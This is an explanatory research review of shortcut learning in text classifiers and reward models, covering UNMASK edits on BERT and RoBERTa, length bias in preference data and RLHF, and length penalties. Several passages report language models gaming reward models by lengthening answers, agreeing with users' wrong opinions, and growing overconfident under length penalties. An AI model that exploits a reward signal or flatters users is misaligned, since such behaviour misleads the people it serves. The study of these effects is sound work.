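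The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is more convincing. For the three patterns that only BERT used, RoBERTa's average shift stayed below three points on the same edits. Researchers could not have predicted this difference from the dataset alone.

Even a clear shift can have causes other than a shortcut. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 kept their label. The other five were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A sound classifier would become less confident of a contradiction after such an edit. If one edit in ten had this effect and lowered the probability by 80 percentage points, the average would fall by eight points, about as much as it did for negation. That is a worst case, and it can't explain the patterns that only BERT used, since a changed label should have affected RoBERTa too.

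The edits for word overlap raise another difficulty. To leave a premise and hypothesis with at most two words in common, an editor has to replace many words with synonyms or paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues found that entailments with low overlap are harder for classifiers even when overlap doesn't predict the label. A classifier that compares meanings but knows some synonyms poorly would also become less confident after such an edit. Comparing these edits with equally extensive ones that leave the overlap high would help to show whether a classifier relies on overlap or has trouble with the synonyms.

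Ravuru and Srivastava also removed several patterns at once when they occurred in the same text, so the shift measured for one pattern may be partly due to another. They acknowledge that each figure is an upper limit on the pattern's own contribution.

The shifts also agree only loosely with HANS, the test in which word overlap misleads. One method of training against shortcuts reduced BERT's shifts by 62% but raised its HANS accuracy only from 52.4% to 56.8%. Another reduced the shifts by 52%, with large differences between runs, and raised HANS accuracy to 63.8%. The two measures needn't match exactly, because HANS tests only overlap and the shifts cover all nine patterns. But a method that reduces the shifts more may not be more accurate on new sentences.

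### What the edits show about words of praise

Film reviews served as a check on the method. Ravuru and Srivastava expected no pattern to pass the final test, because reviews express sentiment through words of praise and complaint. The patterns were mostly short lists of such words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". The ten selected patterns had an average odds ratio of 4.94 on SST-2 and 5.14 on IMDB. Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB ones occurred often enough to test, and BERT used none of them. Its average shift was about 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

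The appendix describes these as correlations that "models have learned to ignore", but the test can't show that, because the edited review must still be positive and so has to express praise in some other way. A crude program could count words of praise, subtract words of complaint and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. "The acting was superb" would score 1. An editor who must remove "superb" but keep the verdict might write "The acting was marvellous", which would also score 1. The program's answer would stay the same even though it relies only on sentiment words.

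The paper prints the version of the GPT-4o instructions for inference, which forbids replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym. But the code only checks whether the listed words are gone. In the paper's example from MNLI, the original hypothesis says that "neither" kind of temple may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version says that the temples "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". Neither new word is on the list, so the method recorded the negation as removed.

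The human reviewer saw only inference pairs and online comments, so the film-review edits were apparently not checked by hand. IMDB reviews are also long, averaging 231 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the rest of the review usually makes the verdict clear when one word is removed. Removing a word may therefore have little effect, whatever the classifier relies on.

The experiment shows that BERT did not learn "superb" as an isolated signal, unconnected to other words of praise, because its predictions would then have shifted. BERT apparently treats different expressions of praise alike. To test whether it relies on praise as such, a researcher would have to change the wording so that the correct label changes, or put the word where it doesn't affect the label. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" should reverse the prediction, and adding "I had expected a superb film" to a complaint should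 leave it unchanged.

Two results in the paper's appendix on sentiment suggest that BERT does rely on these words. The first is that the eight IMDB patterns passed the screening in step 3, which means that BERT called negative reviews positive more often when they contained certain words of praise, or called positive reviews negative more often when they contained certain words of complaint. This evidence is only suggestive, because a bad review that praises the acting is mixed and probably harder to classify anyway.

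Second, the researchers tried to remove the eight patterns from BERT's internal representation with LEACE, which erases the directions that encode them. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that LEACE erased the broader representation of sentiment, not just particular words. The classifier evidently relied on something these words have in common. But LEACE also lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points, so some of the loss on IMDB may come from general damage to the model.

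The result therefore doesn't count against Gardner and colleagues' position. An edit that keeps both the praise and the verdict doesn't test their worry that a classifier ignores context, and the screening result weakly supports that worry.

The experiment doesn't support Eisenstein's position much either. In his view, a sound classifier uses words like "superb", so it should rely on praise to some extent. Ravuru and Srivastava argue similarly that sentiment words are what the task measures, but they knew this from the task, and the edits didn't establish it.

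Bansal and Sharma (2023) warn in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* that making a classifier ignore a feature can be counterproductive if the feature really affects the label. Their method estimates how much a feature affects the label and trains the classifier to give it that much influence. The classifier should then rely a good deal on "superb" and hardly at all on an irrelevant feature.

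Names are easier to test than praise, because removing a name doesn't change the review's sentiment. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actor names in film reviews as shortcuts and controlled their effect. They traced the names to specific attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words.

### Insults and identity words

The sentiment result is harder to interpret because the classifiers behaved differently on toxic comments. On CivilComments, both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten selected patterns. The largest shift came from removing a list of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, compared with 43.0 for religious words and 49.4 for words about sexual orientation.

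Insults help make a comment toxic, much as praise helps make a review positive. If the final test separated such words from irrelevant ones, it should have cleared "idiot" as it cleared "superb". The outcome may instead depend on how easily the classifier recognizes the editor's replacement for the listed word. "Marvellous" is as clearly positive as "superb", but BERT may fail to recognize hostility in a comment that contains no insult. Some edits may also have made the comments milder, although the reviewer checked 50 comments, five for each pattern, and found that 49 had kept their label.

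Six of the ten patterns contained words for identities annotated in the dataset. They covered six of the eight annotated identities, all except male and female, although the method did not use the annotations. Ravuru and Srivastava then balanced the training examples so that no pattern correlated with a label, and retrained only BERT's last layer. Its accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reached 70.1% with the same type of retraining, using groups that people had labelled.

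A simpler search that picked the ten words most associated with a label found only insults, and the same retraining then gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%. GPT-4o's proposals therefore seem to have helped, by including groups of words that a ranking of single words would miss. The edits contributed less. They ruled out one pattern, interjections, because BERT's answers didn't change enough when GPT-4o removed only those. Worst-group accuracy was 71.8% without that pattern and 70.7% with it, a difference smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

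The advantage also depended on the training method. Under product of experts, one of the methods Joshi and colleagues compared, the patterns from UNMASK reached 66.0% and the simple word list 69.3%. Compared with the average of three simpler searches, UNMASK's patterns made the classifier up to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, but up to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic ones. Average accuracy over the 16 groups was nearly the same. Testing which patterns a classifier relies on cannot show whether false alarms or missed attacks matter more to a site.

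### Preference data without a model to test

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first two steps to RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Developers use it to evaluate reward models, which score a language model's answers. The method found patterns in five of its six parts, including these:

| Part of the collection | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
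|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuses a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Ties | Names a Harry Potter house | Preferred | 3.60 |
| Factuality | Has section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

The paper says that its method recovers known biases of reward models, but this experiment did not test a reward model, so the results describe only the preference data. Some of the patterns may be good reasons for a preference. Refusing to reveal somebody's personal information is often the right answer, and so is naming a Harry Potter house if the prompt asks for one. The paper treats the house names as noise specific to one topic.

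*RewardExplainer* (2026) tested which correlated patterns a reward model uses. It generated possible explanations for how the model had scored 50 pairs of answers, then used edited answers to filter the explanations, which left six suspected biases. Further training on answers edited to contain these biases made several reward models more robust to such superficial cues.

### A language model in place of an expert

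In UNMASK, GPT-4o supplies the knowledge of the task that Eisenstein calls for. Yet the patterns selected for film reviews consisted of words such as "excellent", "terrible" and "awful", which an expert would have rejected at once. GPT-4o did not exclude them despite its instructions, and the statistical filter then favoured them because they predict the label so well. On RewardBench2, similar errors would remain in the results because no later step could catch them.

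When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced GPT-4o on MNLI, its candidates included nine of the original ten patterns. This shows that the search is repeatable with another model, but two language models trained on similar text may make the same misjudgements.

The method can also find only patterns that a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava note that this excludes shortcuts based on topic or style. In one part of RewardBench2, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical filter, but they concede that this part may still contain clues that their checks can't detect.

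Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, leave more of the judgement to people. They looked for factors that affect a language model's decisions but don't appear in its written reasoning. They used one language model to suggest factors that might matter, based on 30 applications per task, and another to write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. They then tested whether seven models from 2025 made different hiring, loan or university admission decisions for the two versions.

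One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by four percentage points, though the job description didn't mention languages. Two other models approved more loans when the application was in formal English. Whether a loan officer may consider tone is debatable, and Arcuschin and colleagues explicitly leave it to users to distinguish problematic biases from valid criteria.

They also checked their method in ways that would be useful for UNMASK. A quality filter removed 42% of the proposed factors because the edits also changed something else. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain factors, the method detected 85% of these planted biases. Ravuru and Srivastava instead compared their findings with shortcuts that earlier studies had found in BERT and RoBERTa, which helps confirm familiar shortcuts but does little to validate new ones. Nobody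 appears to have published an independent test of UNMASK.

### Newer models and known shortcuts

BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and the sentiment result comes from a single training run of BERT. Newer models can also learn shortcuts when their training data contain them. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues trained six language models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, one gender made up 95% of one occupation and 5% of the other. The test data reversed these proportions.

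The models relied on gender so heavily that they did worse than chance, averaging 0.27 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Matton and colleagues then had another model rewrite each biography with the other gender and averaged the predictions for both versions, which raised the score to about 0.93.

In a second task, the models judged solutions to maths problems, and each problem ended with a user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". The opinion was usually wrong in the test data. Even without special training, the models' average score was only 0.11, so they tended to follow the user. Averaging over different opinions raised the score to 0.61.

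These edits are easier to interpret than the ones for "superb", because a person's gender doesn't determine their occupation and a user's opinion doesn't make a solution correct. But someone had to know that beforehand, and the method works only when a person has already named the shortcut and listed its possible values.

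## Answer length and other coinciding features in language-model training

Developers train most chat models partly on preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each and a label for the one that a person or program preferred. From these data they train a reward model, which gives any answer a score R. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

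1 / (1 + exp(R2 − R1))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training sets the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Researchers have studied length more than any other feature of language-model answers. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, partly because these contain more information and partly because judges seem to favor length itself.

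### How a slight preference for length grew in training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of length at each stage of this process. Their three datasets contained human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply (RLCD).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
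|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row compares scores before and after training among answers in the same 20-token band of length. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly better after training than before.

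The preference for longer answers is slight in the data but strong in the reward models, and training then more than doubled the length of WebGPT answers. The earlier cases had no equivalent of this last step, because a sentiment classifier can't change the reviews it reads. A language model writes the answers that the reward model scores, so training can push it toward lengths that were rare in the preference data.

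Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. These judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers on WebGPT and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that a penalty for diverging from the original model kept training from just adding repetition, so the answers became more descriptive.

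### Saying more and merely being longer

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's quality into two parts to separate the reasons longer answers win. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate from how unpredictable its text is given the prompt.

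In one study, GPT-4 wrote answers in different ways and also judged them. Answers made by pasting the original three times were longer but added no information, and they lost to the originals more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

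The results show that a judge can reward content and not just length. They don't rule out a preference for length itself, because a triple answer is so obviously defective that even a judge that prefers longer answers might reject it. In one of the paper's examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words about how hard this is to decide, while people preferred a shorter one.

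### What length-controlled scoring removes

AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline, a version of GPT-4, scored 22.9% when prompted for brief answers and 64.3% when prompted for detailed ones.

Their correction predicts each comparison from three terms:

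p(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term represents how good the model is in general, and the instruction term represents how well it does on harder or easier instructions. The length term is c × tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences and c is a fitted coefficient. Because tanh levels off, increasing an already large difference in length has little effect on the term.

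After fitting the terms, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose that c = 1, the other terms are zero, and a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its predicted win rate is then logistic(0.76), or about 68%, and its corrected win rate is 50%.

With the correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is less certain, since it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07. Arena voters may also favour long answers, though Dubois and colleagues still regard their votes as the best available standard.

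The correction separates the effect of length from everything else, but it doesn't separate the deserved part of that effect from the undeserved part. If a model's longer answers win because they include facts that the baseline left out, the length term can absorb that advantage, and setting the term to zero then removes credit the model deserved. Hu and colleagues' alternative, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, also doesn't show how much of the advantage was deserved.

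A more specific comparison holds correctness constant while length varies. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems, where an answer can grow much longer and stay correct. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a wordy correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. They say they want only to stop length from outweighing correctness, not to make reward models neutral about length in general.

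None of the five reward models passed. An older one, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually chose the wordy correct answer over the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave longer answers higher scores on RewardBench2, with a correlation of 0.27. A reward model can penalize wordiness among equally correct answers and still show a positive correlation with length, presumably because longer answers there are often better. Someone who looked only at the correlation would try to reduce it further and make the bias against wordy answers worse.

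### The cost of removing the correlation

Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of applying Gardner and colleagues' rule to length in preference data. They discarded pairs of answers until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model's accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
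| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Reward-model accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points after balancing by length, leaving the WebGPT model barely better than chance. The drop probably overstates the harm. Balancing shrinks the training data, and if the test pairs still favoured longer answers, a model that ignores length would lose points for that reason alone. The reward model trained on balanced Stack data was less accurate but more useful. The language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation with length, and the judges preferred the new answers only 44% of the time.

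Developers can also subtract points for length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution*, using penalties of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four training runs for each. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted less reliably whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

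Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models score confident wording highly and that hedging takes up words, so a length penalty pushes a model toward confidence. Fein and colleagues found the same bias in all five of their reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. The length-penalty experiment shows that the penalty reduced the model's accuracy, but not that it did so through overconfidence, because shorter answers may also leave out steps or facts that help a small model. The experiment also covers only one language model and one reward model.

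A correction can even fail to remove the correlation with length. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores after training, and it cut the average correlation with length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the one that matters, because training compares answers to the same prompt. Similarly, reweighting SNLI to balance single words made word pairs more skewed.

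Fein and colleagues had more success with a narrower correction. They subtracted the average internal representation of concise correct answers from that of wordy correct ones, and removed the resulting direction from each reward model. DeBERTa's correlation with length on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Skywork-Llama-8B's rose slightly, which was the desired change because that model had overcorrected for length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.3%.

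### How length differs from a word

Unlike replacing "pizza" with "soup" in a review, changing the length of an answer always changes something else, because the editor has to add facts, repeat some or pad the text. A researcher must therefore decide what to hold fixed before asking whether a preference is invariant to length. Fein and colleagues chose correctness, and Hu and colleagues tried to hold the amount of information constant. These choices serve the same purpose as the causal model in Eisenstein's approach.

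*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes two methods that differ in the same way as the sides in the dispute about words. ODIN splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part during training. Crome trains the reward model on edited answers so that it learns to distinguish real improvements from changes of style, which depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as an improvement.

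Some formatting features are easier to vary than answer length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type among the features that can bias reward models, and measures each by counting. Removing the exclamation mark from "Sure!" makes no difference to the reader, but a long set of instructions is harder to follow without paragraph breaks. Paragraph breaks can matter without being enough to make an answer good, just as the word "not" can matter in natural language inference without being enough to determine the label.

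The label also changes. Most readers can agree on whether a premise entails a hypothesis, but a preference label records what a judge liked. If the judge likes long answers, the judge really did prefer the long answer. Calling that preference spurious requires another standard, such as what the judge would choose after checking the facts. Lamparth and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the same preferences equally well, and that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are spurious. Eisenstein's claim that counting is not enough therefore applies here too, and even an agreed causal model wouldn't settle which preferences to respect.

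Gardner and colleagues' rule again works better for tests than for training. A leaderboard that ignores length stops developers from raising their rank by making answers longer, even if some long answers deserve to win. Applying the rule to training data can discard useful information or produce the opposite bias.

### When two features always coincide

In all these datasets, some short answers win, but sometimes two features coincide without exception. Suppose every training text in class X is computer code with Spanish wording and every text in class Y is English prose. A classifier could learn to tell code from prose or Spanish from English, and either rule would classify every training text correctly.

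An informal experiment with the language model Qwen3-1.7B tested this case. The prompt said only that each passage belonged to category X or Y. The two rules give opposite answers for Spanish prose and English code, and after training the model classified these passages by language.

The experiment paired 37 features in this way, including tone, jargon, negation and false claims, and trained on both possible combinations of each pair, for a total of 1,326 contests. The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of one feature on the two kinds of text left out of training. Each feature then receives a strength, chosen so that the difference between two strengths matches the margin as closely as possible, similar to chess ratings. If language had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, the predicted margin would be 3, or about a 95% probability of following the language.

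Feature strengths calculated without a given pair of features predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So a sycophancy detector trained only on examples from users who seek reassurance may learn to recognize those users instead.

A feature's measured strength can depend on the method used and on the features it coincides with. Simple probes of the model's internal state ranked features in an order that agreed only weakly with the ranking from full training. In some cases, the combination of features also mattered. For example, a model trained to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned the mood, but it learned the confidence when the moods were swapped. Language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, and AI systems ran much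 of the experiment. The experiment's designer thought that at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but was about 80% confident in the overall account.

The data can't show which feature the developer intended, because p(X | Spanish) and p(X | code) are both 1. Reweighting can't help either, because there is no Spanish prose to give more weight to, whereas SNLI had at least 13 pairs in which "nobody" didn't signal contradiction. Under Gardner and colleagues' rule, both features are spurious, and removing both would leave nothing to learn. In Eisenstein's terms, one needs knowledge of the task, which here includes knowing what the task is. A few labelled examples of Spanish prose would supply that knowledge, and an instruction would supply at least part of it. When the prompt named the intended feature, the trained model usually shifted toward it, although the probes hardly changed.

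The link between a word and a label is often strong but incomplete. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models on restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" correlated with sentiment scores of 3 or 4, then tested them on reviews where the correlation was reversed. They tried seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers, mostly without new human labels. The methods had little systematic effect on how much the models relied on the correlation, perhaps because a model can follow the wrong rule consistently.

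### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Grammar can also coincide with subject matter. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, define a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If questions about geography usually share one pattern, a model may learn to associate the pattern with geography. They report that a model that correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" also answered "France" to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern.

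To test this under controlled conditions, they trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with each fact's usual pattern and with one from another subject, in five versions. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

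| Version of the sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

With the wording used in training, the two smaller models lost 51 and 41 points when the pattern changed, so greater size didn't solve the problem. The antonym row is the best evidence that the models neglected meaning, because they gave the same answer when the sentence meant the opposite.

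If the pattern alone were enough, the sentences in the random-word row should have worked too, so the models must also have relied on some of the words. To avoid hints about the subject, the researchers used neutral wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association" with another. It was unclear from this wording whether the sentence called for a country, a continent or a capital, so the pattern was often the best available clue. A model that used the pattern had arguably learned the task as the data defined it, just as the Qwen model had when it learned Spanish.

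Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection that pairs examples with fixed prompt templates. With synonyms in the prompts, three of the four models were much less accurate at judging the sentiment of tweets when the template was classed as foreign to the task, while Llama-4-Maverick did equally badly with both kinds:

| Model | Familiar templates | Foreign templates |
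|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% | 33% |

Shaib and colleagues' method of classifying templates could produce such gaps by itself. They counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and as foreign if it didn't. A model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would then tend to do worse on the foreign templates, even with synonyms. They call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative for a different reason: only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these data. They didn't test reasoning models.

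They recommend using more varied sentence patterns within each subject. This balances grammar, and it sacrifices less content than balancing length does, because a question about a country can take many grammatical forms and still ask the same thing.
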